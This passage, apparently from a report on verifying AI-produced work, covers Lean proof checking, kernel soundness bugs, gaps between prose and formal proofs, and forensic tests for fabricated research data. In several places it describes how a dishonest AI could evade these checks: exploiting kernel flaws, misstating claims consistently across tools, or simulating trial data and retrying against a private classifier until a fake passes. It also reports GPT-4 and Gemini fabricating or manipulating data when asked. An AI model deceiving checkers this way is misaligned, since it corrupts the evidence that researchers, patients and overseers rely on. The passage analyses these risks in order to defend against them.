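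Lean code released with a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 papers by Buzzard's count (Eigner and colleagues give 719), and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the translations were finished.

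The release also contains some evidence in favour of Lean. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Buzzard adds that nobody has worked through all four questions for many of the other papers yet, though nothing suggests the answers would be bad.

Compiling can also be an obstacle. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code can in theory delete files when it runs. The computer soon ran out of memory, and Buzzard could compile the proof only after Anthropic arranged access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A checker who suspected Anthropic's AI would have wanted a machine from someone else.

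### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), goes through Buzzard's four questions.

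**The statement.** The theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers. The function has no ordinary value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the definition leaves that point out. A dishonest source might alter the definition in its own copy of Mathlib. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ruled this out by comparing the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists this and the other checks with their logs and running times.

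Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the library without errors and obtained the same file of exported proof steps. To fake this result, a source would have had to tamper with all of their computers in the same way.

**Comparison of statements.** Lean files can define their own notation, so a theorem can look like the Riemann hypothesis but mean something else. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared this file with what Alpöge's code proves and found that the statements match. Sutherland also listed the axioms, which are the statements the proof assumes without proving, and found only the three standard ones. A gap in the proof or an assumption of the Riemann hypothesis would have appeared as an extra axiom.

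**Validity.** Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the proof. Sutherland's run of nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took about 28 minutes. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, hit its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker, con-ron, returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Some runs had not finished when Sutherland last updated the page on 20 November. The joint statement the next day reported that Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others had all accepted the proof.

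The kernels worked on an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists the proof steps and contains nothing that can run. Building a Lean project, by contrast, runs code written by the proof's source, which could corrupt the computer so that none of its reports could be trusted. The Lean Language Reference recommends the same order of work for any proof that might be malicious: write the statement in a trusted environment, build the proof in a sandbox, and run the kernels on the export outside the sandbox.

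Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman does not count such a result as known until after studying it personally. Friedman is right that the check gives no understanding of why the theorem is true, but a doubter can repeat the check, which is not possible with most appeals to authority. Sutherland published the files and the commands, and the quickest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes a few minutes on a large machine.

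### A flaw in the kernel

The weak point of this arrangement is the kernel, which failed in July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a programming mistake, a missing check on one complicated kind of definition. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the mistake could have been used to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

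Nanoda had a different bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, and the false proof happened to get past both checkers. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing full proof records for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later de Moura partly answered him by reporting that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes and had found several, all of which nanoda caught. Paulson's other argument, that a smaller kernel has fewer places for mistakes, still stands.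 Lean builds complicated kinds of definition into its kernel, whereas systems such as HOL Light derive them from a few simple principles.

The Collatz case shows why a second kernel gives less protection against a dishonest source than against an honest mistake. An honest mistake that slips through a flaw in one kernel will rarely hit a flaw in another, but an attacker can search each kernel separately and build one proof that uses both flaws. The attack can work if every kernel has a flaw the attacker can find. If each of three kernels independently had a 10% chance of having such a flaw, the chance that all three did would be 0.1%. Extra kernels therefore still help, as long as their flaws are independent and the checker uses current versions.

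A better remedy is a kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, supervised Claude in writing one, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, according to this proof, everything con-leche accepts holds in a corresponding structure in ordinary set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is itself inconsistent. The proof could still fail to protect a user if the compiler, which turns the code into a running program, has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a Rust translation, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. Rust has a different compiler, and the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

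The set theory needed is slightly stronger than the usual one. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

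In the Riemann check, Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the published checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A checker who distrusts Claude should give these parts less weight. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, the human developer Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, and dozens of other people compiled the library. A dishonest Claude would have had to get errors past the kernel, nanoda and these people as well.

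Nobody has reported an AI agent trying to exploit a kernel bug unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the worry "theoretical", having seen no agent try it without being explicitly asked. But Selsam's search showed that agents are capable of it, and a successful attack might go unnoticed for a time. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* wagers that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator, because of either a bug or a subtly wrong statement, and that experts will take at least 48 hours to recognise the flaw.

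### When the written proof differs from the formal one

A paper usually contains a proof in ordinary mathematical prose as well as the Lean code, and checking the code does not check the prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a small example. They gave ChatGPT this argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0

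The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct version is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative in that range. When the user asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factors and returned a valid proof. The theorem is therefore true, but the argument the user wanted to verify is still wrong.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5:

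- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m ≤ C × ‖F‖ up to order m + 4
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m ≤ K × ‖F‖ up to order m + 5

Here F is the given function, N⁻¹ undoes a kind of differentiation, and C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more of F. The two versions differ here because their proofs add up different infinite series. Their bounds on the fluid's pressure also differ, both in the inequality and in the method of proof.

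Bastounis and colleagues agree that Lean has verified the theorem that blow-up occurs. They don't claim that the prose proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't show it is correct. The extra derivative doesn't affect the Lean proof, because its version of the lemma is about functions with derivatives of every order. It could matter to a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma for another problem. A dishonest source could exploit this by publishing a true, machine-checked theorem alongside a false lemma that other people will rely on.

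A better AI translator could not fully close the gap, because Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can translate faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has solutions for every n, then r does not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse. But no algorithm can decide in general whether such an n exists. A careless translation would still compile, because Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0, which gives n = 0 and r = 1.

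This theorem rules out a method that works on every text, but a person can still establish what a particular statement means, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis. For someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the remaining human task as "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant".

Using other AI systems to check that formal statements keep their original meaning has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of these checks. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error.

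### Auditing the translation

Eigner and colleagues turn this analysis into a procedure for checking whether the formal artefact matches the claim. They freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each tool gets its own version of every claim, written from the frozen wording rather than from another tool's code, because copying would spread one misreading to all of them. The tools should also rely on different methods. Lean uses formal proof, for example, while other programs use exact algebra or numerical calculation within a stated tolerance.

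They tried this stage on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The procedure checked each reading separately. Lean and the algebra program Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic calculation, reached no conclusion on either. Only a person who knows what the author meant can choose between the readings.

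Next, an auditor translates each artefact literally back into words and compares the translation with the frozen claim. The auditor also runs perturbation tests, which change one assumption at a time and repeat the check. For example, changing n ≥ 3 to n ≥ 2 in Fermat's Last Theorem should make the proof fail, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the check still passed, the proof could not have depended on that assumption, and the formal statement would probably differ from Fermat's.

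A human makes decisions at four points. Before the run, the human sets the claims and the criteria for success. After the tools finish, the human reviews how the tools interpreted any ambiguous wording. After the audit, the human rules on each mismatch. At the end, the human accepts or rejects the verdicts.

There is little evidence for this procedure so far. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on their example, and they say they are assuming that different tools fail in different cases. In their implementation, one AI writes the versions for all the tools, the translations back into words and the audit. That may be acceptable when the worry is carelessness, but a dishonest AI can misstate a claim in the same way for every tool and then describe the result as faithful. A checker who distrusts the AI would have to write the formal statements independently, as the Lean community did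 for the Riemann hypothesis.

### An answer that anyone can recompute

Some results outside mathematics are almost as easy to verify. Much of the encryption on the internet uses elliptic curves, and a US standard adopted in 2000 derives its curves from seed numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in. Human searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

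Anyone can check this historical claim without trusting Claude, by starting the generator at the stated clock setting and seeing whether it produces the seeds. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed the result this way in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so a wrong generator tried with a billion clock settings would have about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of producing a given seed. A forger could hide the seeds inside a specially written program, but not inside a standard generator with a short clock setting.

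The match makes a backdoor much less plausible, but no recomputation could show how many clock settings the NSA tried before it chose these seeds.

### Premises about the physical world

Unlike most scientific claims, the Riemann hypothesis does not depend on facts about the world. The Navier–Stokes result is closer to physics. Lean has verified that the equations blow up, but they are a model of a fluid, and a real fluid consists of molecules whose speeds cannot become infinite.

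For the fibrosis drug, the AI could give a valid Lean proof that if a cell's collagen output is proportional to a certain enzyme's activity, and the compound lowers that activity by 40%, then collagen output falls by 40%. The proof would be of some use, because Lean requires the author to state each assumption, either in the theorem or as an axiom, so the checker would get a complete list of them. But a kernel takes the assumptions as given, so it would accept the same proof if the AI had invented the 40%. Only measurements on real cells can show whether the compound affects the enzyme at all.

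## Statistical and forensic tests for fabricated data

A checker who cannot repeat a measurement can still search the reported numbers for signs of fabrication. Statisticians and journal editors have developed forensic tests to do this, mostly in response to medical researchers and psychologists who invented or altered their data. Unreliable trials can do harm for years, because later researchers pool them with sound ones in meta-analyses. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite the 2025 VITALITY project, which found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials had changed the direction of the pooled result in 8.4% of those meta-analyses.

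### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest test, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Suppose a paper reports that 28 patients rated their breathlessness in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19.

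With n whole-number answers, the possible means lie 1/n apart. For 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so GRIM detects 72% of means whose decimals were invented at random. With 100 or more answers, every ending is possible and the test is useless. It also doesn't apply to continuous measurements, such as the collagen readings from the 240 wells in the fibrosis package.

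When GRIM's inventors applied it to articles from leading psychology journals, 36 of the 71 articles they could test contained at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data behind nine articles and found a reporting error in all nine. An impossible mean is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but it does not show fraud, because a misprint or a participant who skipped the question can also produce one.

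SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) builds whole datasets that would fit a published summary. Suppose 20 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.35 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.39. The program works as follows:

1. Start with 20 random whole numbers from 1 to 5.
2. Raise or lower individual numbers until the mean is 2.35, which requires a total of 47.
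3. Move pairs of numbers in opposite directions, which changes the spread but not the mean, until the standard deviation is 1.39.
4. Start again from other random numbers to find more solutions.

One solution has eight ones, three twos, five threes, two fours and two fives. Another has seven ones, five twos, five threes and three fives. If many runs find no solution, the summary is probably impossible. If they find some, the checker can ask whether the reconstructed data make sense.

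HackerNoon's *introducing sprite and the case of the carthorse child* applies the method to a study of how many carrots schoolchildren took. In one group of 45 children, the mean was 19.4 and the standard deviation was 19.9. Because nobody can take fewer than zero carrots, at least one child must have taken 40 or more. The maximum could be as low as 40 only if about half the children took none and the other half took 40 each, so with any ordinary spread at least one child would have taken more than 40. The figures are possible, but they give reason to ask what the researchers counted.

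### Groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so the groups' average age, weight and blood pressure at the start should differ only by chance. The British anaesthetist John Carlisle devised a test of whether the differences have the size that chance would produce. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the procedure:

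1. For each baseline variable, calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes.
2. Subtract it from 1, so that a value near 0 means the groups are very alike and a value near 1 means they are very different.
3. Convert each result to a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, and combine the k scores as Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)/√k.
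4. Convert Z back into a single value between 0 and 1.

If the variables are independent and the randomisation was sound, the combined p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a trial reports seven variables, each with a p-value of 0.9. One such close match between the groups is unremarkable. With seven, each z-score is −1.28, which gives a Z of −3.39 and a combined p-value of about 0.0003. Chance would produce groups at least this similar in only about one trial in 3,000.

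In 2012 Carlisle used baseline data to show that one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have been properly randomised, and the resulting investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers. But an extreme result can also come from an honest mistake, as it did in PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet with a combined p-value below 10⁻²¹. Its authors retracted the paper, and Carlisle considers PREDIMED the only earlier case that did not come from deceit.

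Klang and Olsson tried the test on 568 trials added to PubMed in February 2022. They flagged values of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 10% of sound trials should have such values, but 26.2% of these trials did. Some of the excess comes from an honest mistake, in which authors report the standard error as the standard deviation. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is ten times smaller, so the mistake makes trivial differences look very large. Allowing for it lowered the share to 20.6%.

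Correlated variables also cause false alarms. Heavy patients tend to have high blood pressure, for example, but the formula counts weight and blood pressure as separate evidence. If the seven z-scores in the example had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the result would be a one-in-22 event instead of one in 3,000. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the variables in every trial, the flagged share fell to 9.2%, slightly below what chance predicts. They think correlations are unlikely to be that high for all variables in every trial, so some of the excess of flagged trials is probably real. They recommend using the test to choose which trials to examine more closely, since it can't show whether a particular trial is unsound or why.

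### The audit at *Anaesthesia*

Published summaries contain few numbers, and a checker can find much more in individual participant data, the row-by-row records of each person in a trial. Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials that authors submitted between February 2017 and March 2020, and had such records for 153 of them. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports these verdicts:

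| Material available | Trials | Judged to contain false data | Judged "zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual participant data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" covered figures copied from other papers, repeated blocks of rows, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it had so much false data that it would have been retracted if the problem had been discovered after publication. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle's category also includes trials ruined by incompetence.

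Carlisle sorted the spreadsheets in several ways, coloured the cells by value, and looked for repeated sequences and odd patterns in the last digits. One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle found its copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial, after five revisions. In another case Carlisle noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants whose ages, heights or weights had changed from one spreadsheet to the next.

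Fabrication could occasionally be detected from a trial's summary results too. One paper reported 32 rates, such as 26 or 66 patients out of 100, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of all 32 being even would be about one in four billion.

Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask for data, so comparing 44% with 2% is not a fair test. Until early 2019, the journal asked for data only from the 16 trials that already looked suspicious. It then began asking routinely for data from the seven countries that submitted the most trials. About 43% of the 137 later spreadsheets also contained false data, so suspicion about individual trials doesn't explain the high rate, but the mix of countries may explain part of it.

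Carlisle judged 73 trials false, but 61 of them had unremarkable baseline summaries, with a combined p-value above 0.01. A journal that requested data only when this p-value was lower would have missed most of the 73.

The audit had no independent record of which trials were really false, and Carlisle says the paper "records my opinion". Some verdicts may be too harsh, particularly because Carlisle was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie before. Others were too lenient, as shown when second and third looks at the same spreadsheets uncovered false data that the first had missed. Universities could have settled some cases by investigating, but the journal had great difficulty getting them to do so. The audit therefore can't show how often this kind of inspection wrongly flags a sound trial or misses a fabricated one.

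*Anaesthesia* has since requested data more widely. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, the journal asked for participant data and analysis code for every randomised trial it sent to reviewers (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

### Checklists

Most readers never see the participant data, so several groups have written checklists that need only the published paper and public records. TRACT (Trustworthiness in Randomised Clinical Trials) has 19 items, including whether the authors registered the trial before it began, whether they have had papers retracted, whether they recruited patients implausibly fast, and whether nobody dropped out of a long study. Users rate each item as no concern, some concern or major concern. If they rate most items as major concerns, they should consider a fuller investigation, including a request for the participant data.

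Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023) tested a draft of the checklist in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* on a panel of health professionals, editors and researchers. Panel members who assessed the same article with yes-or-no answers agreed on 65% of the ratings, compared with the 50% expected if two people answered by coin toss. Mol and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the checklist, and they set no score at which a trial fails. They also acknowledge that a fabricator can use it to write a paper that satisfies every item.

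A second checklist, INSPECT-SR, is for people who write systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a medical question. *INSPECT-SR* (2025) defines a problematic trial as one whose data or findings raise serious concerns, whether from misconduct or from honest but critical errors. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* likewise says that users don't need proof of deliberate wrongdoing, which suits a checker who can't tell what an AI intended.

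The developers tested INSPECT-SR more extensively than TRACT, but mainly to see whether people could use it. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Alteri, 2025) describes an attempt to apply 72 candidate checks to the trials in 50 Cochrane reviews. Many checks were hard to understand or carry out, which may have led to unwarranted suspicion of some trials. The results were unrelated to the usual risk-of-bias ratings, so a trial that looked well designed on paper was not necessarily trustworthy. The final tool has 21 checks and was endorsed in October 2025, according to Mo and colleagues.

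Checklists can change medical conclusions. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that reviewers applied an earlier Cochrane checklist to 374 trials in 18 reviews. They judged that 95 trials should be excluded, which altered 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six. But nobody knows how many of the 95 were false. To measure a checklist's accuracy, researchers would need trials whose authenticity they had established in some other way. Alfirevic and Weeks (2024), in *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, collected 284 questions from 41 publications on such tools and called for research into which questions distinguish sound trials from unsound ones.

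Many of the items also concern people and institutions, such as the number of authors and their publishing record. An AI system that supplies a dataset has no retraction history to check, and it can easily write an ethics statement.

### Classifiers trained on fakes

Researchers can get round the missing ground truth by making the fakes themselves. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, started with 100 real samples of endometrial cancer. For each sample they had a measurement at 17,156 genes of whether the tumour had gained or lost copies of the gene. They then fabricated 50 further samples by each of three methods:

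- *random*: for each gene, pick any number between the lowest and highest real values;
- *resampled*: for each gene, copy the value from a randomly chosen real sample;
- *imputed*: copy one real sample, delete a tenth of its values, let a program for missing data fill the gaps, and repeat until no original value remains.

Bradshaw and Payne trained five kinds of machine-learning classifier on half of the real and fake samples, then tested them on the other half. Two-thirds of the test samples were real, so labeling every sample "real" would give 67% accuracy. They repeated the experiment 50 times with new fakes.

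On the raw measurements, the classifiers averaged 72–98% for the random fakes but only 58–74% for the resampled ones. Four of the five scored 100% on the imputed fakes, which is surprising because imputation was the most sophisticated method. Two neighbouring genes that rise and fall together in real tumours also did so in the imputed samples, but not in the random or resampled ones.

Bradshaw and Payne then replaced the measurements with the frequency of each digit from 0 to 9 in the first and second decimal places, which gave 20 numbers per sample. They took the idea from Benford's law, which auditors use to look for financial fraud. Under this law, in collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. With the digit frequencies, accuracy rose to 85–99% for the resampled fakes and was at least 96% for the others. The best classifiers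 stayed above 95% accuracy on the imputed fakes even with only about 20 genes.

These scores are for classifiers trained on examples of the same kind of fabrication, and a checker rarely has such examples from a real fraudster. Bradshaw and Payne tried to test their method on papers retracted for fraud, but most of the data had disappeared or were in unusable formats. They considered that a fabricator could use the method to improve a fake, but published it because their code was a proof of concept that would take considerable skill to adapt. They said they would not have released a finished tool.

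That reasoning is weaker now that an AI agent can adapt such code. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of fakes and an AI can run it privately. If the AI generates 500 fake datasets, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The AI then submits that one. A checker can make this harder by keeping the classifier secret and allowing each source only one attempt.

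### Comparing hospitals within a trial

Large trials offer another reference for what real data look like, because many hospitals collect the same measurements. In central statistical monitoring, the trial's coordinators compare the hospitals while the trial is running. A hospital whose blood pressure readings vary much less than those of other hospitals, or nearly always end in 0, may have faulty equipment or invented patients. The coordinators can send someone to investigate. Mo and colleagues mention a commercial system of this kind, CluePoints, whose developer signed a three-year agreement with the FDA in 2024 to develop algorithms for overseeing trials.

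The evidence for these methods is weaker than their adoption might suggest. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) found 30 reports on ways to identify hospitals that need attention. Seven of them used statistical monitoring to look for fraud or misconduct. Of the 30, 21 assessed how well a method worked, typically on real trials with no known integrity problems. Most of these 21 reports gave little information on whether the flagged hospitals had meaningful faults. Several methods appeared to classify hospitals well, but each had gaps in its reporting or a weak result on another measure.

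The comparison also relies on most hospitals being honest. If one hospital in 20 invents its patients, the other 19 show what the numbers should look like. If an AI system supplies or edits the records of all 20, it can make them vary as real hospitals' records do, and the coordinators have no genuine records for comparison. Single-centre studies and the fibrosis assay, which came from one source, have the same weakness.

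### Datasets from a language model

Most of these tests depend on the fabricator being careless. People who make up data choose averages without working out the individual answers, copy and paste rows to save time, favour certain digits and make groups too similar. Inventing thousands of consistent values is tedious for a person, but a computer program can do it easily.

In 2023 the eye surgeons Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent data favouring one of two operations for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. GPT-4 produced a table of patients that supported the desired conclusion. The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson, who led the work on INSPECT-SR, and Zewen Lu to examine the table. They found that many patients' recorded sex did not match their names, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eyesight before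 the operation was unrelated to eyesight afterwards.

Those faults show what a 2023 model did with a simple request, and a more careful source could avoid all of them. An AI that can write and run code could simulate the planned fibrosis trial in four steps:

1. Draw 300 patients with realistic combinations of age, weight and lung function.
2. Assign them to groups with a random number generator.
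3. Calculate each patient's later lung function from the earlier value, the desired drug effect and some random variation.
4. Compute every published figure from the finished table.

A fabricated trial passes GRIM if its means are calculated correctly from rows of generated patient data, and SPRITE can reconstruct it because a matching dataset exists. If the generated patients were assigned to groups at random, the trial passes Carlisle's test as often as an honest one does. Mo and colleagues also conclude that neither GRIM nor SPRITE will detect the fabrication if somebody generates plausible patients and calculates the statistics correctly.

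More recent work suggests that models are getting better at generating realistic data. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for tables of data on surgical patients without giving it examples, and compared the tables' statistical properties with those of VitalDB, a database of real operations. Their aim was legitimate, since artificial records can let researchers share data without exposing patients. But researchers doing this kind of work count a model as successful when its data resemble real data, and a forger wants the same resemblance.

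In materials science, images can be fabricated too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones. Experts were right 40–51% of the time, no better than guessing. Convincing fakes took less than an hour to make with commercial tools. It also reports that language models such as Google's Gemini, when asked, wrote code to manipulate X-ray diffraction data or smooth the curves from battery tests, within minutes and without refusing.

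Neither the GPT-4o study nor the microscopy survey measured how often forensic analysts with a full set of statistical tests would detect a numerical dataset fabricated by a current model. The survey tested judgement by eye, but fakes that look right can still carry a statistical signature that a trained classifier finds easily, as Bradshaw and Payne's imputed samples show. Checkers could train classifiers on the output of known models, but as detection methods become routine, fabricators can adapt their output to pass each one. Mo and colleagues expect any single layer of checks to become less effective over time.

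Real data also contain flaws that a simulation may leave out. Wells at the edge of a laboratory plate lose more water than those in the middle, readings drift during the day, and patients miss appointments around holidays. A simulated assay without edge effects would look suspicious to an experienced biologist. But textbooks and papers describe these effects, so an AI could add them. A checker has a better chance of detecting fabrication with an unpublished local detail, such as the day the laboratory's incubator failed.

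### What a pass or a failure is worth

The earlier calculation of how much evidence the AI's word provides also applies to forensic tests. Suppose 60% of fabricated datasets and 2% of real ones fail a set of tests, and 20% of the datasets a checker receives are fabricated. A failure raises the probability that a dataset is fabricated from 20% to about 88%. A pass lowers it only to about 9%, because 40% of fabricated datasets also pass.

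If the source runs the same tests beforehand and submits only datasets that pass, nearly all of its fabrications will pass. A pass then barely lowers the probability of fabrication, which stays close to 20%.

The meaning of a failure depends on the test. An impossible mean shows that a reported figure is wrong, while an improbable baseline, as in Carlisle's test, shows only that the trial needs a closer look. Either result is reason to stop relying on the dataset until somebody explains it.

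Spinal surgery researchers have disagreed over how much passing a statistical test proves about a trial. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, by Levayer and colleagues, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in the field's trials and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) objects that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can determine whether fraud caused them. It therefore advises against concluding that fraud is either present or absent. The objection is sound, and it applies with more force to an AI that knows how to randomise. Levayer and colleagues assumed that fraud would show up as non-random allocation, but such an AI can simulate a trial with random allocation.

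### Records that the source did not write

Provenance is stronger evidence than any pattern in the numbers because it connects the data to people and objects that the source does not control. In 2020, journals retracted two COVID-19 papers that relied on patient records from the company Surgisphere. Carlisle recounts that all but one of the authors had been unable to see the records. They could not vouch for data they had no access to, which was reason enough to retract the papers whether or not the numbers looked suspicious.

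For a clinical trial, the checker can contact participants. If an AI invented 10% of the 300 patients in the fibrosis trial, a random selection of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one invented patient. Some real patients will have moved or died, so if someone can't be reached, the checker should search hospital records before anyone alleges fraud. Drug regulators' inspectors similarly compare trial data with hospital files. This check does not become weaker as the AI gets better at statistics, because invented patients can't be contacted however realistic their data are.

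For laboratory work, the equivalents are instrument files and sample records. The machine that measures collagen in the 240 wells saves its raw readings with the time and settings. The checker can recalculate the spreadsheet from those readings and compare the times with the laboratory's door log and orders for cells and chemicals. A forger would have to make all of these agree. As with an agent's logs, the AI must not be able to edit these files, so the instrument should send a copy directly to somebody else. Public datasets also need checking, since someone may have tampered with one before the AI downloaded it.

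Leftover material is harder to fake than any file. If the laboratory froze the fluid from each well, the checker can pick 20 tubes at random and have another laboratory measure the collagen. A close match with the spreadsheet would be strong evidence that the wells existed and that the AI reported their values correctly, as long as somebody other than the AI labelled and stored the tubes. The AI could still have left out some wells, so the checker would also have to compare the number of plates the laboratory bought with the number in the data.

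## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

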